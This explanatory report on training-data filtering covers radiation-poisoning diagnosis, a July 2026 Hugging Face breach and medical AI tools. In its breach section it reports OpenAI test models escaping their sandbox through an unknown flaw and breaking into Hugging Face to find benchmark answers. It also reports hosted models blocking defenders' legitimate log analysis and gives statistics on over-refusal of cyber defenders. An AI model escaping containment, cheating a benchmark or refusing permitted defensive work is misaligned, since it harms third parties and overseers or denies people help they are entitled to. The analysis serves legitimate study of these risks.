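By 18 September the other man had broken the source open and sold the pieces to a junkyard. The powder inside glowed blue in the dark, and the junkyard's manager invited neighbours to see it. He gave fragments to his family, and some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. When the manager's wife began vomiting a few days later, a hospital also diagnosed an allergic reaction to food and sent her home. The first patient went into hospital on the 23rd with damaged skin, which doctors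 attributed to a disease. They moved him to the city's Tropical Diseases Hospital, where others with similar symptoms also arrived. The suspected causes included food poisoning, contact dermatitis and pemphigus, a blistering skin disease found in that part of Brazil.

By 28 September the manager's wife had decided that the powder was making everyone ill. That day she took the remains in a bag by bus to the public health department and told a doctor that it was "killing her family". A doctor at the Tropical Diseases Hospital had independently begun to suspect that radiation had caused the patients' skin damage. Both doctors contacted the same colleague, who worked at the hospital and ran the local toxicology information centre. He could therefore connect the bag with the patients. An official at the state environment department suggested asking a medical physicist who happened to be visiting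 the city.

The next morning the physicist borrowed a radiation meter from a government agency that prospected for uranium. He switched it on some distance from the health department, and it read full scale whichever way he pointed it. He assumed the meter was broken and went back for another. He reached the building with the replacement at 10:20, just in time to dissuade the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

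The first meter was probably working, but its scale ended at 30 microgray an hour. Specialists later measured the equivalent of about 400,000 microgray an hour one metre from the bag, roughly 13,000 times the meter's maximum.

The radiation in Goiânia was identified 16 days after the first symptoms and 14 days after the first consultation. Response teams checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, of whom 129 had caesium inside their bodies. Four people died, including a six-year-old girl who had handled fragments while eating.

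All four people who died received their doses after the source reached the junkyard. They might all have lived if the doctor on 15 September had recognised radiation injury and someone had recovered the source at once. A swollen hand and an upset stomach were poor grounds for that diagnosis. The doctor would have had a much better clue if the patient had mentioned taking apart a machine from an old cancer clinic, but the IAEA's account doesn't record what he told anyone about it.

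The IAEA notes that people injured in radiological accidents usually see doctors who don't recognise the cause, so Goiânia's doctors weren't unusually careless. Diagnoses in other accidents included insect bites, snake bites, viral infections and chemical poisoning.

### Three weeks in London

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer living in London, swallowed polonium-210 on 1 November 2006 and began vomiting that night. The ambulance crew who came the following night thought he had a bug or flu. The Litvinenko Inquiry's *Report into the death of Alexander Litvinenko* (2016) sets out what happened after a second ambulance took him to Barnet Hospital:

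| Date in November | Finding | How doctors or investigators interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Vomiting, diarrhoea and dehydration | Gastroenteritis |
| 4–13 | Blood cell counts fall | Gastroenteritis, or a reaction to an antibiotic |
| 15 | A Geiger counter detects nothing | No sign of a radioactive poison |
| 16 | A poisons unit's preliminary tests point to thallium, a toxic metal | Thallium poisoning |
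| 20–21 | Thallium level is too low, and the nerves show no significant damage | Not thallium; possibly a radioactive substance |
| 22 | A laboratory finds polonium in his urine | A false reading caused by the plastic bottle |
| 23 | The laboratory tests a fresh litre of urine | Polonium poisoning |

The laboratory was the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), where Britain develops its nuclear weapons. Police received the confirmed result between about 3 and 5 p.m. on 23 November, and Litvinenko died that evening.

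Litvinenko's wife had asked about poisoning around 9 November, but a consultant told her it was unlikely. Andres Virchis, a blood specialist, took over his care on 13 November and thought he looked like a leukaemia patient after intensive chemotherapy and whole-body irradiation. A doctor at Barnet then proposed in the medical notes a check for radioactive poisons. This was about eight days before AWE confirmed radioactive poisoning, but the Geiger counter seemed to rule it out.

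### Why the Geiger counter missed it

Polonium-210 decays mainly by emitting alpha particles, which do great damage to nearby cells but travel only a few cell widths through tissue, so almost none can escape the body. UNIAN's *How UK scientists solved Alexander Litvinenko riddle*, a reposted Guardian article, explains that Geiger counters easily detect beta and gamma radiation but that alpha radiation needs special detectors. Even holding one of those against the patient's skin would probably not have helped, because the skin stops the particles.

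Gamma rays do pass through the body, but polonium-210 emits very few of them. According to Chemistry World's *Anonymous forensic investigators and chemists tracked trail left by dissident's killers*, it emits a gamma ray in only 0.001% of its decays. The IAEA gives 84% for caesium-137. For the same number of decays, the caesium therefore produces about 84,000 times as many:

0.84 ÷ 0.00001 = 84,000

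A borrowed prospecting meter could detect the Goiânia source from down the street, but a patient in London could carry a fatal amount of polonium without setting off a Geiger counter at his bedside. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) used gamma-ray spectrometry, which sorts gamma rays by energy, to find the few that polonium emits at a characteristic energy.

The thallium result was misleading for a different reason. The review *Selected Political Criminal Poisonings in the Years 1978–2020* explains that polonium and thallium can both cause hair loss and changes in the blood, but thallium also causes painful nerve damage, which helps doctors tell them apart. Litvinenko's doctors noticed that he didn't have this nerve damage. In the meantime they had given him Prussian blue, which removes thallium from the body and which Brazilian doctors had used against caesium in Goiânia. He reported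 feeling much better on it, which must have made the wrong diagnosis seem more plausible.

On 21 November the poisons unit at Guy's Hospital told his doctors to consider radioactive substances and gave them AWE's contact details. That same day a toxicologist said on television that the poison was radioactive thallium. He named the wrong element, but his interview led police to send samples to AWE. Once someone had requested the specialist test, the laboratory detected polonium overnight. People at the meeting to discuss the result attributed it to the sample bottle, which caused another day's delay.

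Identifying the polonium earlier probably wouldn't have saved Litvinenko. A radiation expert told the inquiry that death was inevitable at the doses his bone marrow, kidneys and liver had received. But it would have helped people around him, since the poison had contaminated both hospitals and several hotels, restaurants and offices. More than 800 people later gave urine samples so that health officials could check whether they had taken in polonium.

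### When a web search was enough

Text alone can sometimes suggest the right diagnosis to doctors. *Thallium group poisoning incident in Japan 2011* (Namba, Suzuki and colleagues, 2013) describes five workers from a pharmaceutical factory who came to a Yokohama emergency department with leg pain three weeks after drinking tea together. Three had lost a lot of hair. The doctors searched the internet for "lower extremity pain", "hair loss" and "poison", and the results suggested several metals. They thought thallium most likely because the factory used it. They immediately ordered blood tests and the antidote, and the tests confirmed thallium.

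The doctors had an easier case than their colleagues in London because their patients had unusual symptoms and shared a workplace, and one blood test could check for several metals. A capable language model could have made the same suggestion, perhaps faster, but the doctors would still have needed the blood test.

In London, a model given Litvinenko's symptoms might well have suggested thallium first, as the experts did. It could have been more useful on 15 November if someone had asked it whether a negative Geiger reading ruled out a radioactive poison. The correct answer is that it doesn't rule out an alpha emitter, and with that information a urine sample might have gone to AWE six days earlier. The people who met on 22 November also had to decide whether to believe an unexpected reading, and a second measurement was a better way to settle that than consulting any text.

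### Whom a doctor can call today

A doctor who suspects radiation can now find guidance in minutes. REMM (Radiation Emergency Medical Management) is a free US government website on diagnosing and treating radiation injuries. Rutgers University Libraries' *REMM* describes the site as written for people without expertise in radiation medicine. Any hospital can download most of it in advance and use it offline. The IAEA's *Medical Management of Persons Internally Contaminated with Radionuclides* (2018) is a free manual for medical staff treating patients who have swallowed or inhaled radioactive material.

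But a doctor has to suspect radiation before opening either of them. When the US government redesigned REMM in 2015, the official John Koerner said that medical staff "are often unfamiliar with radiation illness" (American Hospital Association, *HHS redesigns website radiation emergency medical management*, 2015). The doctor who diagnosed a food allergy in Goiânia would have had no reason to look at a website about radiation.

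For advice about a particular patient, the doctor can telephone the Radiation Emergency Assistance Center/Training Site (REAC/TS) in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the US Department of Energy funds. According to *Radiation Medical Management* from ORISE, the institute that houses the centre, REAC/TS helps medical staff and first responders worldwide at any hour. Outside office hours, callers ring a general number and ask for REAC/TS. The centre can also send doctors, nurses or paramedics, and specialists in radiation protection. A call might produce useful advice within minutes, but a team would probably need many hours to reach a distant hospital.

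ORISE's *The Medical Aspects of Radiation Incidents* lists what REAC/TS will ask callers, including which radioactive material or device was involved, what the laboratory tests show and what readings a radiation survey gave. ORISE accepts that callers won't know everything, but the phone line is clearly most useful once someone has taken measurements. REAC/TS's *Radiation Patient Treatment* (2024), a flowchart for hospitals, tells staff to identify whether the radiation is alpha, beta or gamma and to start a 24-hour urine collection. If Litvinenko's doctors had followed those steps in the first week, AWE would probably have had a suitable sample much sooner.

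REAC/TS also runs a laboratory that estimates a patient's dose by counting damaged chromosomes in blood cells. Doctors in Brazil used the same kind of test to separate severely irradiated people from those who didn't need intensive care. A small hospital can't run this test and may not own a suitable radiation meter, but in the United States it can ask the state for help. The Alabama Department of Public Health's *Radiological Emergency Assistance Contacts* (2025), for example, directs callers to the county emergency agency first, then to the state's 24-hour centre, and if necessary to a radiation duty officer.

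The IAEA's Response and Assistance Network (RANET) can provide more equipment and specialists, but only a national government can request them. Member countries register the help they could offer, such as medical support, radiation surveys and searches for lost sources. Gulf Today (2024) reported that 43 countries had registered. According to an IAEA factsheet, governments can ask for help at any hour, but registered countries don't have to provide it. A doctor would have to persuade national officials first, and in Goiânia the physicist needed persistence just to see the state's health secretary. RANET is a good substitute for missing national expertise once a government has accepted that it has an emergency, but it can't help a doctor who is puzzled by one patient.

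### What a filter might remove

All these services depend on someone suspecting radiation, and a general model could help with that. How much filtering would weaken this help depends on which documents are removed. A filter aimed at radiological weapons might delete medical chapters on radiation sickness, because they name caesium-137 and polonium-210 and may discuss attacks. It would be less likely to delete ordinary text about cancer treatment, the source of Virchis's comparison. A filtered model could perhaps make the same comparison if a doctor described hair loss, failing bone marrow and a damaged gut. It could probably also identify an old radiotherapy machine as a possible danger.

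Nobody appears to have measured this. Anthropic's hazard questions covered only biology and chemistry, and *Deep Ignorance* covered only biology.

A hospital could restore much of the missing text by adding REMM to a retrieval system. As in the botulism case, the collection would also need a table linking symptoms to causes. The table should list radiation as a possible cause of vomiting, hair loss and low blood counts, and warn that a negative Geiger reading doesn't rule out radiation.

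## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: security work without a hosted model

When an intruder broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had a log of over 17,000 of the intruder's actions, more than its staff could read. The hosted AI models they first used to analyse it blocked the requests, so they ran an open-weight model on their own computers and finished the analysis. That model was also a general model with plenty of knowledge about hacking, so the case does not show that security teams could cope if general models lacked that knowledge.

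### From the alert to the reconstruction

The intruder was an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands by itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it got in through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users, where a malicious dataset made a server run the agent's code. The agent then collected passwords and access keys and used them to move into several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

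Hugging Face's monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warning signs from the thousands of harmless ones that any large platform produces each day. Several related signs together exposed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that somebody saw the weekend's warnings late. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, credits the open-weight model with the detection as well, but the company's post mentions that model only for the analysis that followed.

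The responders needed to know what the agent had done, which credentials it had touched, and which of its actions were decoys. They first sent the log to leading models through commercial APIs, which let a customer's software use a hosted model. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked it. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's Fable 5 was among the models they tried. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the safeguards couldn't distinguish defending from attacking, and that the process was also slower and more expensive.

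The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released in June. Analysis agents running on it went through the whole log, rebuilt the order of events, listed the traces that would reveal the intruder on other machines, and mapped the credentials. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials went to an outside provider, which would have been a reason to prefer it even if the hosted models had done the analysis.

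A fuller account followed on 27 July. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the recovered log contains about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. The agent had cut much of its code into pieces and encrypted it, and GLM-5.2 helped the responders decipher most of it. The responders had the log because, while fighting the intrusion, they copied records from an outside server that the agent was using as its base.

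Some arithmetic makes the company's estimate believable. An analyst who spent only 30 seconds on each action would need about 147 hours:

17,600 × 0.5 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 147 hours

Four analysts working eight hours a day would take four or five days, and half a minute is very little time for an encrypted command. But nobody ran the comparison, and the company doesn't say how much time it lost to the blocked requests. Bianco (2026) claims in *The safety penalty*, a post from Cisco's threat research group Talos, that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay in its post, and Jernite described the switch as quick.

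### OpenAI's account

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it didn't know whose model was behind it. The answer came five days later:

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agent takes the first action that responders later recovered |
| 13 | The agent takes the last recovered action |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible and that it has given Hugging Face trusted access |
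| 24 | Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and other organisations publish a letter in favour of open-weight models |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline; Anthropic's chief executive replies to the letter |

OpenAI (2026) had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' maximum capability, the company had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that normally block risky requests. The models used a previously unknown flaw to escape the closed test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions.

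OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity but did not at first connect it with the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the company discovered its role in the breach. After an internal investigation, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

By the time the two teams spoke, Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion and was using open models to reconstruct it. OpenAI then admitted the company to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security teams less restricted models. This could help Hugging Face strengthen its defences, but it came too late for the first analysis.

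OpenAI's account shows that the agent ran on a developer's own models with their safeguards turned down. On 16 July, Hugging Face had guessed that it ran on either a hosted model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an unrestricted open-weight model. Because no outside attacker could have rented or downloaded the models it actually used, the breach is poor evidence about which models criminals use, though it is still good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender.

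### Why GLM-5.2 was available

The hosted models' safeguards blocked the log, and nothing suggests that the models lacked the knowledge to analyse it. OpenAI could relax its restrictions for Hugging Face within days, but no provider could have restored knowledge that had been filtered out that quickly.

GLM-5.2 could replace the hosted models because it had learned from text about attacks and its safeguards didn't stop the work. If every developer had filtered out such text, any open-weight model the responders downloaded would have had the same gap in its knowledge. The breach is therefore evidence of what defenders lose when only some models are restricted. Hugging Face would have lost almost nothing that week if Anthropic and OpenAI had filtered the training data of their hosted models, since those models were already blocking its requests, but it could have lost days if Z.ai had done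 the same for GLM-5.2.

This complicates the argument that developers should filter open-weight models first because users can remove their refusals. Defenders download such models for much the same reason, so that no provider can switch them off or restrict them during an emergency.

How much a filtered GLM-5.2 could still have done is uncertain. Much of the work was general programming, such as joining pieces of code, recognising an encoding and ordering events by time. A filter that left programming intact would probably preserve those abilities. The log was also in the prompt, and the biology models in *Deep Ignorance* could use supplied text on a subject they had not been trained on. But those models were given abstracts that contained the answer, whereas the log contained commands without explanations. Telling a decoy from a real theft requires knowledge of what thieves usually do next,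 and security reports that explain this closely resemble the text a hacking filter would remove.

Nobody appears to have trained a model on data without hacking text and then given it an intrusion log. The nearest thing to a warning came in June 2026, when the US government restricted distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that users could bypass their cyber safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports experts' fears that developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders already rely on. Removing those abilities would be much closer to filtering the training data than stricter refusals are.

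Few other firms could have done what Hugging Face did. Its business is hosting open-weight models, so it had suitable computers and people who knew how to run a large model at short notice. Bianco argues that most security teams can't afford to build or run anything comparable and have in effect handed that part of their work to a few providers. One commenter on Hugging Face's post wondered whether a much smaller model would be enough for a company without such machines. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on "4 sparks", apparently meaning Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Even if that's right, a company would have to buy them, install the model and test it before an attack, and Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model vetted and ready in advance.

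### Refusals in a student competition

One company's experience can't show how often models refuse defenders. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of US students protect working computer systems while professionals attack them. All the prompts came from people with permission to do the work, so the researchers counted any refusal as a mistake.

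The models refused 12.2% of the time. The rate varied widely with the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

"Refused" here includes outright refusals, suggestions to consult a professional, and answers too general to act on. The researchers used software to recognise typical phrases and sorted the prompts into tasks by keyword, so some prompts are probably in the wrong row. The figure for hardening is surprisingly high, since closing unused accounts and tightening permissions does little to help an attacker.

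Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. But the words alone don't explain the refusals, because a simple record of attack vocabulary and claims of permission predicted them barely better than chance. Embeddings, which capture a prompt's overall meaning, predicted them much more accurately. The models seem to have learned to recognize a broad class of dangerous-sounding requests, which often includes defenders' questions.

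The models refused students more often when they said they were authorised. The refusal rate was 21.8% for prompts with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% for prompts without one. The prompts with such phrases might have been harder requests, so the researchers removed the phrase from the refused prompts. The refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. A likely explanation is that attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models have learned to associate the claim with attacks. When a prompt combined attack vocabulary with a claim of permission, the refusal rate reached 50%.

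These last results come from a small part of the data. If *x* is the share of prompts that mention permission, the overall rate has to satisfy:

21.8*x* + 11.6(1 − *x*) = 12.2

That gives *x* ≈ 0.06, or roughly 140 prompts. The same calculation gives about 120 prompts with attack vocabulary, and the 50% figure must come from even fewer. The direction of the effect is probably right, but an analyst shouldn't expect exactly half of such requests to fail.

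The models Campbell and colleagues tested are also old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 all date from 2024, and had refusal rates of 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6%. Meta found somewhat lower rates for newer models, from 2.4% to 11.0%, but it used different prompts, so the two sets of results can't show a trend. Providers have also changed how they restrict this work. According to *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters report on CNA, Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model and GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block cyber work.

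The row for log analysis shows why the student results shouldn't be applied to a real breach. No student was refused help with log analysis, but the hosted models blocked that work for Hugging Face. Students probably asked about ordinary logs in ordinary language, whereas Hugging Face had to submit thousands of live attack commands. A firm that tests a model on practice questions could easily decide that it's reliable and discover the problem during an attack. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse real work.

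### One suspicious script

Security teams analysed intrusions long before they had language models, and their older tools still work. Suppose an analyst at a company with 300 employees gets an alert about a script on a server that processes customers' files. Nobody remembers installing the script. Most of it is a long string of unreadable characters, which a few lines at the end decode and run. The hosted model the company pays for declines to explain the script, and the company has no model of its own. The timings below are rough estimates.

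*Detection rules.* The alert came from a rule, a written pattern that software compares with files or logs. Security researchers publish thousands of free rules in two common formats, YARA for files and Sigma for logs. This rule matched because scripts that unpack and run hidden text are unusual on such a server. The analyst can read the rule in a minute and see why the script looks suspicious, but some legitimate installers do the same thing. Rules also tend to be written after the attacks they detect. Elastic, which sells security software, could write about detecting an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face only after the victim had described it.

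*Threat intelligence.* Next, the analyst checks whether anyone else has seen the script. A program turns the file into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and the analyst looks it up in a service such as VirusTotal, which collects results from dozens of antivirus products. This takes about a minute. A match can lead to a name for the script and published advice about it. But changing a single character produces a different hash, so if an attacker writes a new script for each victim, the lookup won't find a match. The analyst could upload the whole file for checking, but the service's paying customers could then download it, along with any passwords it contains.

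The outside address the script contacts is another clue, since companies exchange lists of addresses that attackers use. It would have been a weak clue in July. OpenAI found that its models had used public services, such as sites for sharing code snippets. Many employees use these services legitimately, so a company can't treat every connection to them as an attack.

*A malware sandbox.* The analyst then runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records everything a program does. CAPE is free, and several companies sell access to others. After perhaps ten minutes, the report shows that the script looked for the server's cloud credentials and created a scheduled task to restart itself. This is often the most useful step because the analyst doesn't have to decode anything. But the sandbox may reveal nothing if the script detects it, or if the outside server that supplies the script's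 decryption key no longer responds. Hugging Face's intruder split its code into encrypted pieces, so a single piece would have revealed little in a sandbox.

If the sandbox fails, the analyst has to decode the script. A simple script might take ten minutes with CyberChef, a free tool from the British intelligence agency GCHQ that can undo common encodings. A well-disguised script can take a skilled person a day, and a company of this size may not employ anyone with that skill, so a general model would help a great deal.

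*MITRE ATT&CK.* Once the analyst knows what the script does, MITRE ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, can help them decide what to check next. The entries for stealing cloud credentials and for scheduled tasks describe how known groups have used each method, how to detect it and how to limit the damage. In half an hour, the analyst might learn that people who steal such credentials commonly use them to reach stored files, and which logs would show it. But an analyst who can't tell what the script does won't know which of several hundred entries to open.

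*Vulnerability databases.* The analyst also needs to find out how the script got onto the server. If the server runs software with a known flaw, a public database will list the affected versions and usually link to the fix. A database wouldn't have helped at Hugging Face, where the agent abused features of the company's own system for loading datasets, and it can't help with a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows of it.

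Finally, the company can hire incident responders. Companies with a standing contract can often reach one within hours, while others may wait days for an available team and pay more. Responders have worked on many break-ins, so they can supply most of the knowledge a general model would. Hugging Face called in outside forensic specialists even though it had GLM-5.2. A responder who relies on hosted models could run into the same blocks as the client.

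Even when every tool works, the analyst has to combine the results by hand. The sandbox shows that the script looked for credentials, but someone has to find out which ones were on that server, what they give access to, and whether anybody has used them since. Someone also has to search the other servers for the same traces and decide whether to disconnect the affected server. Disconnecting it would stop the script but also interrupt service for customers, and it might erase evidence held in memory.

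Working through one script this way takes an afternoon, and a cooperative model might save an hour or two. A model saves more time on larger attacks. ATT&CK and VirusTotal work as well on the thousandth item as on the first, but an analyst has to look up each item and remember how it relates to the others. GLM-5.2 did that work for Hugging Face, and none of the older tools can do it.

A filtered model might help with part of this work if the company gave it the right documents. ATT&CK suits retrieval because it is free, well organised and divided into short numbered entries. With those entries in its prompt, the model might match the script's actions to known methods. Whether it could decode the script would depend on how much programming knowledge it retained after filtering.

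### The public vulnerability databases

Two US programmes provide most of the public information on known flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which MITRE runs with government money, gives each flaw a number and a short description. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the standards agency NIST, adds a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. Companies' scanning software uses that list to find vulnerable machines.

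NIST's vulnerability database and the CVE programme have both looked fragile. In February 2024, NIST cut back its analysis of new flaws because it couldn't keep up, and thousands of entries piled up without scores or product lists. An analyst can still look up such a flaw by its number, but a scanner may not match it to the company's software. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract for the CVE programme was about to expire. The US cybersecurity agency CISA extended it at the last moment by eleven months, so the funding came up for decision again in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face breach.

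Neither episode took the databases offline. As with WISER and the NIOSH Pocket Guide, late or incomplete entries are more likely to hurt users than the loss of the website. Small companies are affected most, because a large company can buy a commercial database that adds the missing details, while the analyst at a company of 300 probably depends on the free one.

Schemes for sharing threat information have had similar trouble. For years, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center used federal funding to warn US states, towns and school districts about cyberattacks. That funding ended in September 2025, and the centre moved to paid membership. A small town that can't pay the fee loses the warnings, even though the information still exists.

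Attackers' use of AI also adds to these programmes' work, because if models find flaws faster, people have to number, describe and score more of them. A language model could draft many of the entries, but it would have to understand the flaws, and a model trained on data with hacking text filtered out might not.

### The dispute over open models

The breach became public while American technology companies were arguing with their government about open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and officials were considering a ban on Chinese models. NVIDIA's letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, initially had 25 signatories, including Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August, with OpenAI among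 the later signatories.

After the breach, Nvidia argued in support of open models that defenders who can't run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines are held back when speed matters most, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). It also conceded that people can misuse open models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further and saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models don't refuse.

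Bianco makes this case in the most detail. He calls the time that defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty", which attackers avoid by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. He thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting because hosted models reasoned so much better than open ones. Now that the gap has narrowed, he wants security teams to have the final say over what their AI may do, either by keeping a second model in reserve or by using one that never refuses. His conclusion holds for a company that can run such a model well, but one that can't may still be better off with a hosted model that refuses some requests.

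In a post for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that wide access necessarily favours defenders and considered the opposite at least as likely. Safeguards are hard to apply to an open-weight model, nobody can monitor how people use it, and its developer can't recall it after release. For example, he feared that in biology an attacker with a capable model could act quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines.

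The example works well for biology but doesn't settle the question for computer security. Hugging Face closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials within days, and a software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight. But many organisations install fixes late, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't installed them. The balance between attack and defence could well differ between the two fields, in which case a developer might have good reason to filter hazard knowledge from one but not the other.

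Amodei argued that banning Chinese models for American businesses wouldn't stop criminals from using them. He called instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wanted hosted models to keep their safeguards but give different users different levels of access. CNA also reports that providers hesitate to relax those safeguards because attackers in recent break-ins had persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work.

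Almost everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products and incident response. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that the company was using safety to protect that business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American labs from competition but denied that this was his aim.

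Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than many of the people who cited it. The company wrote in its disclosure that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its complaint on to the providers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further, writing on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". The company's responders needed access for themselves and already had a model that provided it, so their experience supports keeping a tested model in reserve much more strongly than it supports removing restrictions for everyone.

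## AI models built for medicine and biology

Hugging Face's responders got around the blocked requests by switching to a different general model. A doctor whose general model lacks much information about nerve agents or anthrax could turn to an AI system built for medicine, but many of those systems are built on general models. If the general model's developer filtered that information out of the training data, the medical system may lack it too.

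### Three ways to build a medical model

A developer can train a model from scratch on medical text. Stanford University's BioMedLM, for example, was trained only on abstracts and papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. Such a model doesn't build on a general one, so it can learn about nerve agents if its own training text covers them. But training from scratch is expensive, and a model learns little about everyday language from medical papers. A developer who adds web text from a ready-made collection also has to check whether somebody has already filtered it.

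Training a general model further on medical text is much cheaper than training a medical model from scratch. The resulting model keeps the general model's command of language and any gaps in its knowledge that the medical text doesn't fill. Ordinary hospital records probably wouldn't fill a gap on nerve agents or inhalational anthrax, because most hospitals never see a case.

Retrieval gives a general model passages from medical journals and guidelines, often under licence, without changing the model itself. The passages can supply missing facts, but a filtered model may still search for the wrong thing, as in the botulism example.

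### What doctors can use in 2026

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from medical literature and is free to verified health professionals in the United States. It has content agreements with the medical journals *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenEvidence (2025) announced that the *New England Journal* agreement covers everything the journal's publisher has issued since 1990. That should include the report by Bush and colleagues on the first anthrax patient of 2001, so the service has at least some of the relevant case literature.

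It's harder to find out which model writes a medical assistant's answers. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant attached to a widely used clinical reference work. Both tools rely heavily on retrieval, but the researchers didn't know either one's underlying architecture. Without that information, a hospital can't tell whether its medical assistant runs on a filtered model.

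The team compared the two tools with three general models on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and 500 health prompts with a marking scheme that reflects doctors' judgements (HealthBench):

| System | Type | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 91.4% | 87.7% |
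| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4% | 75.2% |

On the exam questions, the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the clinical tools could be due to chance. The gap is much larger on HealthBench, which includes prompts about when to refer someone for emergency care, a decision that matters in poisoning cases. However, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading and might have favoured GPT-5, a model from the same company. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that retrieving the wrong material may have hurt the clinical tools' performance.

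A later study in *Nature Medicine* also ranked general models above the two clinical tools. According to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, one part of the study used 100 questions that doctors had asked a general-purpose model during their work, and 12 US clinicians compared the answers without knowing which system had written them. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and irreparable methodological failings. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post from a company that sells medical AI, cites a preprint in which OpenEvidence did better. In that study, 149 doctors graded answers to 620 questions that users had sent to OpenEvidence. In both studies, the winner was the kind of system that users had originally asked. People may well ask each tool the sort of question it handles best, so a hospital would learn more from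 testing both on its own questions.

These evaluations cover medicine as a whole. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 25 rare or difficult poisoning cases. OpenEvidence, Gemini and Perplexity each diagnosed 24 correctly, and the other four diagnosed 22 or 23. That is too few cases to rank the systems, and a score of 24 out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 80%. Still, all seven did well, so OpenEvidence had no visible advantage over general models that already know toxicology. A filtered general model might do much worse, but the study doesn't appear to have included one.

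Brown and colleagues also noticed that one of the OpenAI models sometimes gave specific doses or antidote details that a doctor would have to check carefully, which is a good reason to prefer a system that links to its sources. The conference abstract by Brown and colleagues doesn't list the poisons, and neither it nor the study by Vishwanath and colleagues gives separate results for bioterror agents or radiation injury. Evidence is scarce even for ordinary drugs. Pharmacy Times (2026) searched PubMed in July and found only two studies of the accuracy of OpenEvidence's drug information.

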